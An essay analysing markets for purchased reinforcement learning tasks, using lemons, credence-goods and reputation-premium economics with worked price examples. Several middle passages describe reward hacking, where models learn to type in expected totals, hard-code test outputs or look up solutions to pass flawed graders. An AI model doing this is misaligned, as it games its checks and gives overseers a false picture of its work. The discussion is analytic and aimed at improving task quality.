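# Hidden defects in purchased reinforcement learning tasks: late discovery, prices and trust

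## What AI labs buy, and three ways its quality can be hidden

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it tries and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Companies that develop large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ("labs" for short), use it to teach those models to write software, operate websites and do office work. This training requires many practice problems, each with an automatic way to grade the answer, and the labs buy many of these problems from outside firms.

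A practice problem of this kind can have a fault that nobody notices at delivery. The marking may be too strict or too lax, or the simulated software may return old data, and the model trains on the result either way. The lab may find the fault late in a training run, blame its own training recipe instead (the algorithm, settings, data mix and length of run), or never find the fault. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what happens to prices, trust and sellers' care when buyers learn about quality late or not at all. They mostly had canned food, car repair and surgery in mind, but the same question applies to this trade.

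### How a task trains a model

A task has three parts: a prompt, the software in which the model acts (the environment), and a grader that scores the attempt. Vendors often sell them together, and people in the trade use the words loosely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at vendors and labs for the research institute Epoch AI, give a clone of Excel as one example. The prompt asks the model to build a pivot table showing revenue by region from a raw dataset. The model works in the clone, and the grader compares the output with a reference solution.

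During training the model attempts this task many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. Suppose the grader gives 4 of 64 rollouts a score of 1 and the other 60 a score of 0. Algorithms such as GRPO improve a model by comparing rollouts of the same task. Leaving out a rescaling step, GRPO subtracts the average score (4/64, or about 0.06) from each rollout's score, so a pass gets +0.94 and a fail gets −0.06. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in passing rollouts more likely and those in failing ones slightly less likely. If all 64 pass or all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. That is why Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that are hard but solvable, and why a lab might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

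This arithmetic does not check whether the pivot table was right. If one of the four passing rollouts contained invented totals and the grader missed it, that rollout counts as much in the update as each of the three correct ones. On a task with pass rate p, each pass counts for 1 − p and each fail for −p. On hard tasks p is small, so a wrongly rewarded attempt counts for nearly +1, while a wrongly rejected one counts for a small negative amount when it should have counted for nearly +1.

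### Who sells tasks, who buys them, and for what

Specialist startups build environments for software engineering, computer use, mathematics and finance. Older data firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to supply mainly human-labelled data but now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that these older firms appeal to labs mainly because they can put people on a project faster than a lab could hire them. The two groups are merging to some extent. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026).

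The buyers are the large labs and younger developers known in the industry as neolabs. Surge supplies training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that relies on Fast Company for the list. Chinese labs buy as well. The newsletter ChinaTalk obtained data showing that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, and it counts at least nine American companies that sell training data to Chinese labs. It is unclear how much of that business consists of environments, because the published spending estimate covers a broader category, as EconoTimes noted in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Some sales are not exclusive, so a single faulty grader can end up in the training of several competing models.

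Labs also build tasks themselves. This avoids the vendor's margin, keeps their training priorities confidential, and lets them use their own expertise in fields such as AI research. So a lab that distrusts its vendors can build its own tasks instead, at least in the domains it knows well. One founder recently saw "substantially more in-housing".

Reinforcement learning is the main use of what labs buy. An employee of one startup estimated that labs make perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks, the tests on which they compare models. Labs also use tasks for supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect successful rollouts and train the model to imitate them. For fine-tuning, a lab can pick out one good rollout and manage without a dependable grader, but reinforcement learning needs many rollouts and a grader that can tell them apart. The same sloppy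 grader might therefore do little harm to one customer and a lot to another. One founder said that labs trailing the leaders lean toward fine-tuning because large reinforcement learning pipelines are hard to build.

Vendors often do not know how much their customers use environments to produce model solutions and how much they use them for reinforcement learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that this question would be "pretty hard to answer". Such a vendor learns which of its graders failed only if the customer tells it, and a customer that wants to keep its priorities secret has a reason to say little.

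Barber and Denain's sources are anonymous, and many of them sell the product, so their accounts are better evidence of how the trade works than of how good the product is. Even so, several sellers said their main bottleneck was keeping quality up while producing more tasks, and one founder said this was what limited revenue.

### What can be wrong with a task

The most detailed list of faults comes from a buyer, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. It appeared in the newsletter Latent Space under a title that calls the products "janky". Most of the cases are schematic, with no vendor, lab or date, so they show how a fault causes harm but give little evidence of how common it is.

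The first problem is faulty software. Stale data is harder to notice than a crash because it produces no error message. In Auriel W's example, a simulated customer database for a sales agent has a caching bug, and under heavy load it returns records from minutes ago. The agent makes sensible decisions based on wrong information, gets a low score, and learns to avoid the correct workflow. The Excel clone could fail in the same way. If the model corrects an entry but the clone keeps using the old one, a properly built pivot table will show the wrong revenue for the northern region. The grader would then mark the model down, even though the grader itself has no fault to repair.

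Incomplete resets cause a similar problem. If the clone does not clear the workbook between rollouts, the pivot table from one attempt is still there when the next begins, and the model can collect a reward for work it did not do in that attempt. Auriel W also describes simulated services that return a default value when a call takes too long. A model trained on those services learns that certain actions always succeed immediately, and never learns to retry. Auriel W advises making the software fail loudly, because losing a rollout does less harm than training on a bad one, and treating an environment failure rate above 5% as a fault in the software, not the model. The 5% threshold is a practitioner's rule of thumb with no published data behind it, and the failure rate includes only failures that somebody has recognised. One spreadsheet clone may serve hundreds of tasks, whereas coding environments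 more often hold a single task each, so a bug in the clone can spoil every task that touches it.

Other tasks are impossible. Suppose the raw dataset has no column for region. Every rollout fails, so every difference from the average is zero. This wastes the lab's computing time but doesn't teach the model anything false. Impossible tasks are difficult to tell from ones that are merely hard. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts before they accept a task, though one saw a case for including some tasks at 0%, because these can become learnable as the model improves. The test can also reject a sound task by chance. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, it will fail all 64 rollouts about 27% of the time. One founder's remedy was to have a second person solve the task blind, which settles whether it is possible but takes an expert's time.

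A false negative is a correct attempt that the grader rejects. Suppose the reference solution lists regions alphabetically, the grader compares cell by cell, and the prompt doesn't specify an order. A model that sorts the regions by revenue, as many managers would prefer, fails. The damage here might be slight, such as a harmless preference for alphabetical order. It is worse when the rejected solution uses a better method than the reference, because training then pushes the model away from the better method.

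The opposite error, a false positive, rewards a wrong attempt. Auriel W gives the example of a customer support agent whose grader checks whether the ticket's status has changed from open to resolved, though the customer may still have the problem. In the spreadsheet task, a grader that checks only the grand total will pass a table with two regions' figures swapped.

How much harm a false positive does depends on whether the model can learn to trigger it. If a grader's small rounding tolerance occasionally lets through a table that has lost a few minor rows, no repeatable behaviour earns that reward, so the error mostly adds noise. But if a grader reads the displayed numbers and never checks whether a pivot table exists, a rollout can pass by working out the totals some other way and typing them into the cells. Training makes that behaviour more likely, so it appears in more of the next rollouts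 and is rewarded again. This second kind of false positive is an exploitable error, and a model that uses one is reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the task was meant to require. In Auriel W's coding example, the grader checks only whether the tests pass, and the agent learns to write the expected outputs straight into the program. An interviewee at a neolab told Barber and Denain that a model can also look up the solution or open later versions of the code repository, where the fix already exists.

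Interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though, according to Barber and Denain, models have become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year. Exploitable errors can also hide other defects. A task that is impossible because the dataset has no region column still meets the minimum pass rate if one rollout in 64 exploits the grader. That pass counts for +0.98, and no legitimate success on the task offsets it.

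A task can be faulty even when its grader scores every answer correctly. Auriel W mentions simulated data that is cleaner than real data, with no typos or missing fields, and environments with a shortcut button that the real product lacks. A model trained on such tasks will do badly on a real company's spreadsheet.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

These faults differ in when a buyer could notice them, and economists classify qualities on the same basis. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates a distinction that Nelson first drew in 1970. Buyers can determine search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before purchase. They can determine experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only after purchase. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which have value but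 are not revealed by normal use, so the buyer has to pay for further information to assess them. Its example, quoted in *Contesting fake news* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2025), is the removal of an appendix. The operation was right if the organ was diseased, but the patient can't tell from recovering whether it was.

Under the third definition, a credence quality is one that the buyer could check in principle, but only by spending more than they are willing to. A patient could pay a pathologist to examine the appendix, for example, and a lab could train its model twice, once with a suspect batch of tasks and once without.

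*The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of the field, recommended applying the terms "experience" and "credence" to a product's attributes, although people often apply them to whole products. Nelson, too, wrote of the qualities of a brand. The distinction matters because a single product can have attributes of different kinds. A shopper can read the size of a can of tuna on the shelf and learn its taste at dinner, but can't tell by inspecting or eating it whether the fishermen spared the dolphins.

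The spreadsheet task has qualities of all three kinds. If the vendor supplies samples, a lab can open the workbook, read the prompt and check the reference table by hand before paying, so these are search qualities. Whether the Excel clone stays up when thousands of rollouts run at once and whether the model gets better at pivot tables are experience qualities. Whether the task taught the model anything bad is close to a credence quality. Suppose the finished model has a mild habit of typing in totals where a formula belongs. It trained on many tasks from several sources, so the habit may have come from this grader, another one or the lab's recipe.

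Which kind of defect a task has depends on the buyer's effort as well as on the product. A lab that reads its trajectories, the step-by-step records of rollouts, may catch the typed-in totals in the first week, while a lab that watches only the average score will think the model is improving at spreadsheets. The same grader therefore has an experience defect for the first lab and a credence defect for the second. The seller may know no more than the inattentive buyer, since failing to read trajectories comes first in Latent Space's list of Auriel W's complaints about vendors.

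### Two meanings of "credence good"

Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, and only one suits a purchased task well. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the clearest distinction between the two.

In one tradition, the buyer relies on an expert to tell him what he needs. A mechanic, for example, diagnoses a car, makes either a cheap or an expensive repair, and sends a bill. The driver can then tell whether the car runs, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. In Dulleck and colleagues' model, the consumer needs high quality with probability h and low quality with probability 1 − h, but doesn't know which he needs. He gets a value v if the quality he receives is sufficient and zero if it is not. The seller can cheat by doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment), or billing for work never done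 (overcharging). Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, hold that the problem depends on both the expert's superior knowledge and the saving from buying diagnosis and repair in one place. Karni co-wrote the 1973 paper, so this is presumably close to its original idea.

The other tradition concerns products with an attribute that buyers cannot observe even after use, such as organic vegetables, dolphin-friendly tuna and electricity from low-emission plants. The buyer knows what he wants but observes neither what he got nor the benefit from it. Rehsmann and colleagues call these "label credence goods" because the buyer has to rely on a label.

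A purchased task is mostly like the tuna. The lab knows that it wants pivot-table tasks with a sound grader at a certain difficulty. It receives something that looks like that, but it may not be able to tell, even after training, whether the grader was sound. Neither Barber and Denain nor Auriel W uses the economists' vocabulary, so this comparison applies the theory to the trade rather than reporting how the trade describes itself, but it fits fairly well.

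The garage is a worse comparison, although Dulleck and colleagues count the provision of software among their prime examples of credence goods. A client who asks a consultant which program to install relies on the consultant to diagnose what they need. A lab usually doesn't need that diagnosis, because it has the model, the training results and a research staff, and knows more about the model's weaknesses than the vendor does. The garage model also assumes that the driver gains nothing from quality beyond what the car needs. Extra robustness in a grader is still useful to a lab, because a stronger model may find a way past a check that was adequate for a weaker one.

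The diagnosis meaning still applies in some marginal cases. A lab with a small team may let the vendor decide which skills its model lacks, and can end up with tasks it did not need. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews three kinds of cheating that also have counterparts here. A neolab researcher asked Barber and Denain how one makes sure that contractors hired for their expertise are "not just using LLMs". Billing for an expert's hours when a chatbot wrote the task would be overcharging.

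The tuna comparison is inexact in two ways. First, buyers can't taste whether tuna was caught by dolphin-friendly fishing, but a bad grader affects the model, so the lab may eventually notice strange rollouts or get complaints from users. Some defects that look like credence defects at delivery are therefore experience defects with a long delay, and the length of that delay matters a good deal for the vendor's incentives.

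Sellers also differ in what they know. The fisherman knows how he caught the fish, and in the model of Rehsmann and colleagues, the firms know the quality of every product on the market, while consumers do not. A task vendor may not know that its grader has a loophole, because the loophole appears only when a capable model has trained against the grader for long enough. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a task against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". The vendor knows how many iterations it went through before shipping, but the lab cannot tell from the finished task. When economists ask whether a seller cuts corners, they are asking about this effort, which is hidden only from the buyer even when neither side knows about the defect.

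## The case that hidden defects drive quality down

On the most pessimistic view of this trade, careful vendors cannot make a living in it. A lab that can't tell a well-tested task from a careless one will pay the same for both, and the careless one costs less to make. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made this argument about used cars. An owner who has driven a car for a while has a good idea of whether it is a lemon, or bad car, but a buyer can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who tends to keep it, so the cars left on the market are worse on average than before.

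### Akerlof's argument with tasks instead of cars

Suppose a sound task is worth $1,500 to a lab and costs a vendor $1,000 to make, while a flawed task costs less and is worth only $200. These figures are invented, though they are in the range of $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave for the price of a task. The lab knows that a share q of the tasks on the market are sound, but not which ones. The most it will pay for any task is the average value:

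1,500q + 200(1 − q) = 200 + 1,300q

Vendors will make sound tasks only if the price covers the $1,000 each one costs to make, so q has to be at least 800/1,300, or about 62%. If 80% of tasks are sound, the lab will pay up to $1,240 and both sides gain. If only half are sound, the lab will pay at most $850, and vendors lose at least $150 on every sound task they sell. They stop making them, so q and the price keep falling until only flawed tasks are left (if anyone can make them for under $200). The market loses sound tasks even though each is worth $500 more to the lab than it costs to make. Akerlof counts this kind of lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

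Quality can also fall in a market that starts above 62%. Suppose there are 20 vendors of equal size, and one lets all its tasks go from sound to flawed. Each of its tasks is now worth $1,300 less, but the market average drops by only a twentieth of that, or $65. If the price follows the average, the vendor loses $65 per task and saves whatever it used to spend on quality, which may be several hundred dollars. The other 19 vendors also lose $65 per task, and they have the same incentive to cut quality. Akerlof's general point is that the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provided it. This assumes that labs judge vendors as a group. If a lab keeps a separate record for each vendor, the calculation changes, and the case for repeat business rests on that difference.

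With more than two grades of quality, trade can stop entirely. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from worthless to excellent, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose the same is true of tasks, which cost vendors anywhere from $0 to $2,000 to make, spread evenly, and are each worth 50% more than that to the lab. At a price of $1,000, vendors offer only the tasks that cost them $1,000 or less. Those cost $500 on average and are worth an average of $750 to the lab, so the lab won't pay $1,000. If it offers $750, vendors withdraw the tasks that cost them more than that, and the rest are worth about $560 on average. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades, even though every task is worth more to the lab than to the vendor.

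A value of $200 for a flawed task may be too high. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, warns vendors that a broken harness, the software that runs the model through a task, is "actively making the model worse." If a flawed task does $500 of harm, the most a lab will pay is 1,500q − 500(1 − q), and the share of tasks that must be sound rises from 62% to 75%. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which simulates a lemons market for finished AI systems, also treats a bad purchase as a loss to the buyer. Wasted computing can push the threshold higher. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the environment company Mechanize that labs spend around $2,400 on computing per task during training. If a flawed task wastes all of that and teaches the model nothing, and the $1,500 value of a sound task is already net of computing, at least 87% of tasks must be sound.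 A lab that notices the flaw early and drops the task loses less.

### Who says something like this

Some people in the trade make similar complaints. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that there are good reasons to train on clones of websites, but that in practice people "vibe code" them, meaning they let a language model write the software with little checking. The researcher said the result is "a large amount of useless bad environments."

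The researcher's complaint about buggy websites is evidence of low quality, but weak evidence for the lemons argument. Akerlof's mechanism requires defects that buyers can't see. Bugs in websites are mostly visible, and the researcher evidently noticed them. A buyer who sees rust on a used car can offer less for it or walk away, without hurting the owner of the clean car next to it. The complaint is also one person's impression and isn't backed by a count of defects.

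Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, come closer to this argument, though they write about datasets, not tasks. They call a dataset a particularly awkward experience good, because its quality depends on what the buyer will use it for and nobody can verify its accuracy from the file alone. Buyers therefore pay an average price, and good data leaves the market. They add that uncertain buyers tend to favor large incumbents, whose size is at least some evidence of quality. If so, a small vendor with excellent tasks has another disadvantage besides its costs.

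The book is a preprint, and it argues this point from theory. It doesn't show that good sellers of data have left the market, let alone good sellers of tasks. Its most useful addition concerns datasheets, standard descriptions of a dataset's origin and contents that sellers can attach. A buyer learns a lot from a datasheet if an auditor checks its claims and false ones are expensive for the seller, but nothing if any seller can write a flattering one at the same cost. The same applies to a vendor's assurance that it tested a grader against reward hacking.

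### Vendors who do not know either

One objection is that the car owner in Akerlof's model knows the car's quality, while many vendors know neither the loopholes in their graders nor what labs do with their tasks. Darapaneni and colleagues are not quite consistent about what sellers know. In one passage they write that the seller may not know what the data is for, but in a later table of market frictions they write that the seller knows whether the data suits its purpose and the buyer doesn't.

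The difference matters because the downward spiral depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. Akerlof compares his example with one in which both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality, and trade continues. Suppose half of all tasks are flawed, nobody can tell which, and every task costs $700 to make. The average task is worth $850 to the lab, so the two sides can agree on a price between $700 and $850. No vendor withdraws its sound tasks, because no vendor knows which ones they are, so quality stays mediocre but does not fall. To the extent that vendors know as little as labs, this is not a pure lemons market.

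The pessimist can reasonably reply that a vendor who doesn't know about a particular loophole still knows how hard it looked for one. Suppose $400 of the $1,000 cost of a sound task goes on testing. For simplicity, assume that tested tasks are always sound and that untested ones are flawed 60% of the time, with a flawed task worth $200 as before. An untested task then costs $600 and is worth $720 on average (40% of $1,500 plus 60% of $200). Testing adds $780 of value for $400, so the buyer and vendor would both like to trade tested tasks at, say, $1,200.

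After they sign, the vendor can skip the tests, keep the $400 and deliver files that look the same. The vendor doesn't know which of its tasks are flawed, so it isn't hiding a known flaw. A lab that expects this will pay no more than $720, and competition between vendors pushes the price down toward $600. Trade continues, but only in untested tasks, each of which creates $120 of value instead of the $500 a tested one would have created. If a flawed task does $500 of harm, an untested task is worth only $300 on average, which is less than it costs to make, so trade stops.

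Economists call this problem moral hazard: the seller takes too little care because the buyer can't observe it. The used-car problem, in which sellers know the quality of what they have and the better ones withdraw, is adverse selection. The task trade could have both. Vendors know their own habits even when they don't know their own defects, and a lab that can't tell careful firms from careless ones will pay all of them the same. With the figures above, and flawed tasks worth $200, careful vendors cover their costs only while they supply at least 36% of all tasks. (That corresponds to the same 62% of sound tasks, because 40% of the untested ones are sound by luck.)

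A contract that penalizes only known defects also gives vendors a reason not to look for them. A vendor that finds a loophole has to pay for a repair or knowingly ship a bad task. It can avoid that choice by not looking, and still truthfully say that it knows of no defects.

This answer works only for flaws that the vendor could have found. The lab's newest model may find some loopholes that no model available to the vendor can find. More testing by the vendor would not have caught those, whatever the penalty. The best the two sides can do is agree on a price that reflects the risk.

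### When cutting corners pays on a single sale

For a vendor that expects to sell to a lab only once, cutting corners pays when

saving > chance of being caught × loss if caught

In the example, the vendor saves $400 by skipping the tests. It is caught only if the untested task is flawed (60%), the lab notices the flaw (say 50%), and the lab traces it to this task rather than to its own training recipe (say another 50%). The chance of all three is 15%. If the worst penalty is a refund of the $1,200 price, the vendor's expected loss is $180, so it gains $220 on average by skipping the tests. To deter this, the lab would need a penalty of about $2,670, more than twice the price. If it can get only a refund, it would have to find and trace about 56% of flawed tasks, compared with 25% in this example.

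A vendor that knows about a flaw faces a similar choice. Because the flaw is certain, the vendor has a 25% chance of being caught and an expected loss of $300. If the repair costs $400, the vendor still does better to ship the task as it is, so with these numbers dishonesty is profitable, as neglect is.

Mistaken blame weakens deterrence further. Suppose the lab also wrongly blames a sound task 5% of the time. The careful vendor is then blamed for 5% of its tasks and the careless one for 17%. Testing lowers the chance of blame by only 12 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about $3,330 before testing pays for itself. If a lab punishes vendors more or less at random, they have no reason to test.

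The result depends on the probabilities, which are guesses. A vendor that hopes to sell to the same lab next quarter also risks losing future sales as well as having to give a refund.

### Three ways to cheat

Sellers can save on more than testing. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyzes a garage that both diagnoses and repairs cars. The garage can cheat in three ways, and each has a counterpart in the sale of reinforcement learning tasks.

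Undertreatment corresponds to skipped testing, which leaves the lab without the grader it needed, one that holds up against a strong model. Overcharging corresponds to billing for checks that nobody made, such as a second expert's blind attempt at the task. A vendor that sells untested tasks at the tested price may do both. In the example, 60% of its tasks are flawed, and for those the lab pays for testing and gets a bad task. The lab also overpays for the 40% that happen to be sound, but its model trains well on them, so the lab will probably never find out.

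Overtreatment here would mean selling a lab a more elaborate replica than it needs. Barber and Denain report that a typical website clone costs about $20,000 and a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack around $300,000. A lab that wants its model to practise searching channels and posting messages might need only the cheaper clone. A vendor that earns 20% on either would make $4,000 on the clone and $60,000 on the replica, so it has a reason to recommend the replica. A lab that knows what it needs can ignore that advice. A vendor short of engineers also has less reason to overbuild, because the same people could be earning money on another contract. Dulleck and Kerschbamer end their paper by recommending experts with a long queue of customers, for much the same reason.

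Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that overtreatment pays only when overcharging isn't possible. A garage that can bill for an unneeded new engine without fitting it has no reason to fit it. A lab can open a replica and check that the features are there, so a vendor has to build the features it bills for. But the vendor can bill for testing it hasn't done, because the lab can't see testing. If labs buy based on what they can see, money will move toward features that look good in a demonstration and away from the work that makes a grader hard to fool. None of the sources here measures whether this happens.

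### Whether prices alone can keep vendors honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result is more hopeful than Akerlof's: hidden information alone isn't enough to produce fraud, because sellers can set prices that remove their own reason to cheat, and buyers can tell this from the prices. In their model, this works at no cost under three conditions: buyers are alike, a buyer who gets a diagnosis is committed to having the same seller do the repair, and the buyer either can verify which repair he got (verifiability) or is protected against an insufficient one (liability).

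If the lab could verify testing, a vendor could charge $700 for an untested task and $1,100 for a tested one. It would make $100 either way, so it would have no reason to push the lab toward the wrong one. If the lab can't verify testing, the vendor can charge $1,100, deliver the untested task and make $500. A seller that is liable for failed jobs instead charges one flat fee whatever the job needs, so it does the cheapest work that is good enough. For example, a vendor might charge $1,100 for every task and compensate the lab for any that turn out to be flawed.

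Without verifiability or liability, sellers always do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. Buyers expect this, so they pay only what the cheap repair is worth to them, or they don't buy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer say this case resembles a hidden-action version of Akerlof's lemons, and the market in $600 untested tasks is an example. Their model doesn't fit task vendors exactly, because it assumes the garage diagnoses perfectly and deliberately leaves out experts whose diagnostic effort nobody can observe, while unobservable effort is most of the problem with task vendors.

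Labs train different models and use tasks in different ways. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that buyers are never exactly alike, but in their model the differences do harm only when sellers have market power. Limited capacity can give sellers that power, and some vendors do struggle to produce good tasks fast enough. A seller with market power may give serious advice to some customers and sell the others something that doesn't fit their needs. Labs also aren't committed to one vendor, since they can go to a competitor or build tasks themselves. In the garage model, this lack of commitment causes trouble only when buyers can't verify the repair, because some of them then pay for two diagnoses. A lab mostly diagnoses its own model, so the commitment condition probably matters least here.

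Buyers must therefore rely mostly on verifiability and liability. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. Firms that restore historic cars photograph each step for the same purpose. A vendor could similarly hand over the rollouts from its own attempts to break the grader. But the old part is useful evidence only if the driver can tell what it is and that it came from his car. In the same way, a log of 500 failed attacks on a grader proves little if the attacks were weak. Verifiability is therefore partly achievable, but it requires someone at the lab with the skill and time to judge the attacks.

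Making vendors liable for defects raises a problem that Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe for car repairs. A bad repair may hold for a while, so the garage's liability has to last long enough to cover a late breakdown. But the longer it lasts, the more likely the car is to break down for an unrelated reason, and a driver with full compensation has less reason to look after the car. Similarly, a grader's loophole may show up only late in training, when the lab has changed its settings and mixed in tasks from other vendors. A vendor that promised to pay for any bad result would be insuring the lab's training recipe as well as its own tasks, and the lab would have less reason to be careful with either. A vendor can sensibly promise to replace a task when the lab can point to the faulty line in the grader, but that promise doesn't cover defects nobody finds.

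Dulleck and Kerschbamer say that even where both conditions fail, an expert may stay honest to protect a reputation, or to keep a customer who will often need more work. A lab that signs a new contract for tasks every quarter is that kind of customer.

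## The case that repeat business pays for quality

A quarterly contract with a lab is often worth six or seven figures, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, and a vendor will usually want another. The lemons argument doesn't account for this repeat business.

On this view, a task is an experience good, which a buyer can judge only after using it. The lab pays, trains on the task, finds out weeks or months later how good it was, and then decides whether to order again. A vendor that wants the next order works carefully now, even though nobody can see that care at delivery. This happens only if good tasks are worth a higher price to the lab and the higher price changes what the vendor does.

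### Why a cheap task can be a false economy

The nearest thing to this view in the trade itself is an essay from August 2025. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should buy fewer and better tasks, because the computing that a task uses up in training can cost far more than a cheap task does. Their arithmetic starts from the number of tokens (word fragments) in the record of one attempt:

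500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

The $15 is what xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model at the time. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 64 attempts per task to train its R1 model. Labs reuse tasks across research and production runs, and the essay calls five reuses a conservative assumption.

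The half-million tokens was a projection. Attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of coding problems, averaged about 20,000 tokens, and the most advanced training tasks the company had seen averaged about 100,000. The projection was five times that, because Epoch AI had observed that transcripts were growing fivefold a year. The $2,400 therefore began as a forecast for the middle of 2026, though Barber and Denain cite it as what labs spend on a task. At 100,000 tokens, the same five runs cost $480, which fits the essay's claim that paying much less than about $500 for a task was already inefficient.

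Erdil and colleagues compare a $100 task that uses $2,400 of computing to a Ferrari on cheap tires. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab can buy $200 tasks, of which 40% are sound, or $1,200 tasks that are always sound. If computing were free, the cheap tasks would be the better deal, at $500 per sound task instead of $1,200. With $2,400 of computing on every task, sound or not, the cheap ones cost $6,500 per sound task and the expensive ones $3,600. The expensive tasks are the better deal whenever computing costs more than about $470 per task.

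So it matters whether $2,400 is roughly right. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that the computing for a hard software engineering task costs between $10 and $1,000. The two estimates assume similar numbers of attempts (320 in the essay, 100 to 1,000 in the post) but very different costs per attempt ($7.50 in the essay, $0.10 to $1 in the post). A reader of the post thought its figure was ten or a hundred times too low. The essay's use of a retail price is also open to doubt, because it assumes that a lab could have sold the same computing to customers at that price. If the real cost is a third of the retail price, the lifetime figure falls to $800, which is still enough to make the expensive tasks the better choice in the example.

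The conclusion is more sensitive to how soon the lab notices flawed tasks. If the lab finds and drops every flawed task after one run, each one wastes $480 instead of $2,400, and the cheap tasks cost about $3,620 per sound task, almost the same as the expensive ones. The argument is strongest for a lab that doesn't catch bad tasks early, but such a lab will also find it hardest to tell which vendor deserves the higher price.

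Mechanize, which published the essay, builds environments and sells them to leading AI labs. According to Dataconomy (2025), it concentrates on a small number of high-fidelity environments, reportedly works with Anthropic, and offers engineers salaries of up to $500,000. If each task sells once, an engineer would have to produce 250 tasks a year at $2,000 each, or 2,500 at $200, to cover a $500,000 salary. Mechanize therefore needs labs to pay for quality, which is a reason to be careful with the inputs to the essay's multiplication, though it doesn't make the multiplication wrong. The essay also predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, which is above the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees later gave.

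Even if every number is right, the essay explains only why a lab would want good tasks. It predicts that suppliers with deep expertise and rigorous validation will win, but doesn't explain how a lab would recognize them. A lab can offer $2,000 for a task and still receive one that cost the vendor $400 to make.

### Why the price has to exceed the cost

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises and it doesn't value honesty for its own sake. They showed that the threat of losing customers isn't enough when competition has pushed the price down to the cost of careful work, even if every customer hears about the cheating immediately. At that price, a vendor makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave and has no reason to give up the gain from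 cheating.

The price therefore has to include a quality premium, an amount above cost that makes honest work more profitable than cutting corners. Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money" that buyers pay the seller. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because their customers had to trust them with precious metals.

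In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Carl Shapiro worked out how large the premium must be. Much of the algebra is also in his 1980 working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*.

Suppose a careful task costs a vendor $1,000, as in the earlier examples, but a careless one now costs only $400 because the vendor can save on the expert's time as well as on testing. Suppose also that the vendor discounts future income at 5% a quarter, or about 22% a year, and that the lab always discovers careless work after one quarter. Cutting corners saves $600 once. A premium of $30 per task every quarter, starting next quarter and continuing indefinitely, is worth $30/0.05 = $600 today. The vendor is therefore indifferent at a price of $1,030 and prefers to be honest at any higher price.

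In Shapiro's model, other firms can't compete away the $30 premium, because a newcomer has no reputation and has to sell its first task at the price of careless work. It spends $1,000 on a task that brings in $400. The $600 loss buys a reputation that brings in $30 a quarter, a return of exactly 5%. The premium therefore only repays what the vendor spent on earning the lab's trust, and is not excess profit.

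### When the lab may not notice

Labs don't always discover careless work, and when they do, they may not know which vendor did it. The detection rate, q, is the chance per quarter that the lab finds a defect and correctly traces it to the vendor. (In the lemons example, q was the share of sound tasks.) The price is p, careful work costs cH, careless work costs cL, and the discount rate per quarter is r.

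A vendor that cuts corners saves cH − cL now. An honest vendor earns p − cH on each later sale, and that income, starting next quarter, is worth (p − cH)/r today. The careless vendor loses it with probability q. Careful work is at least as profitable if the expected loss is no smaller than the saving:

q(p − cH)/r ≥ cH − cL

Multiplying both sides by r/q and adding cH gives the lowest price that keeps the vendor careful:

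p ≥ cH + (r/q)(cH − cL)

A vendor that plans to cut corners every quarter until the lab catches it faces the same threshold. Shapiro's 1980 paper has the same formula, with 1 − γ in place of q, where γ is the chance that buyers don't observe the true quality. The only change for tasks is that q must be the chance that the lab both finds a defect and traces it to the vendor, since a lab that blames its own training recipe won't punish the vendor.

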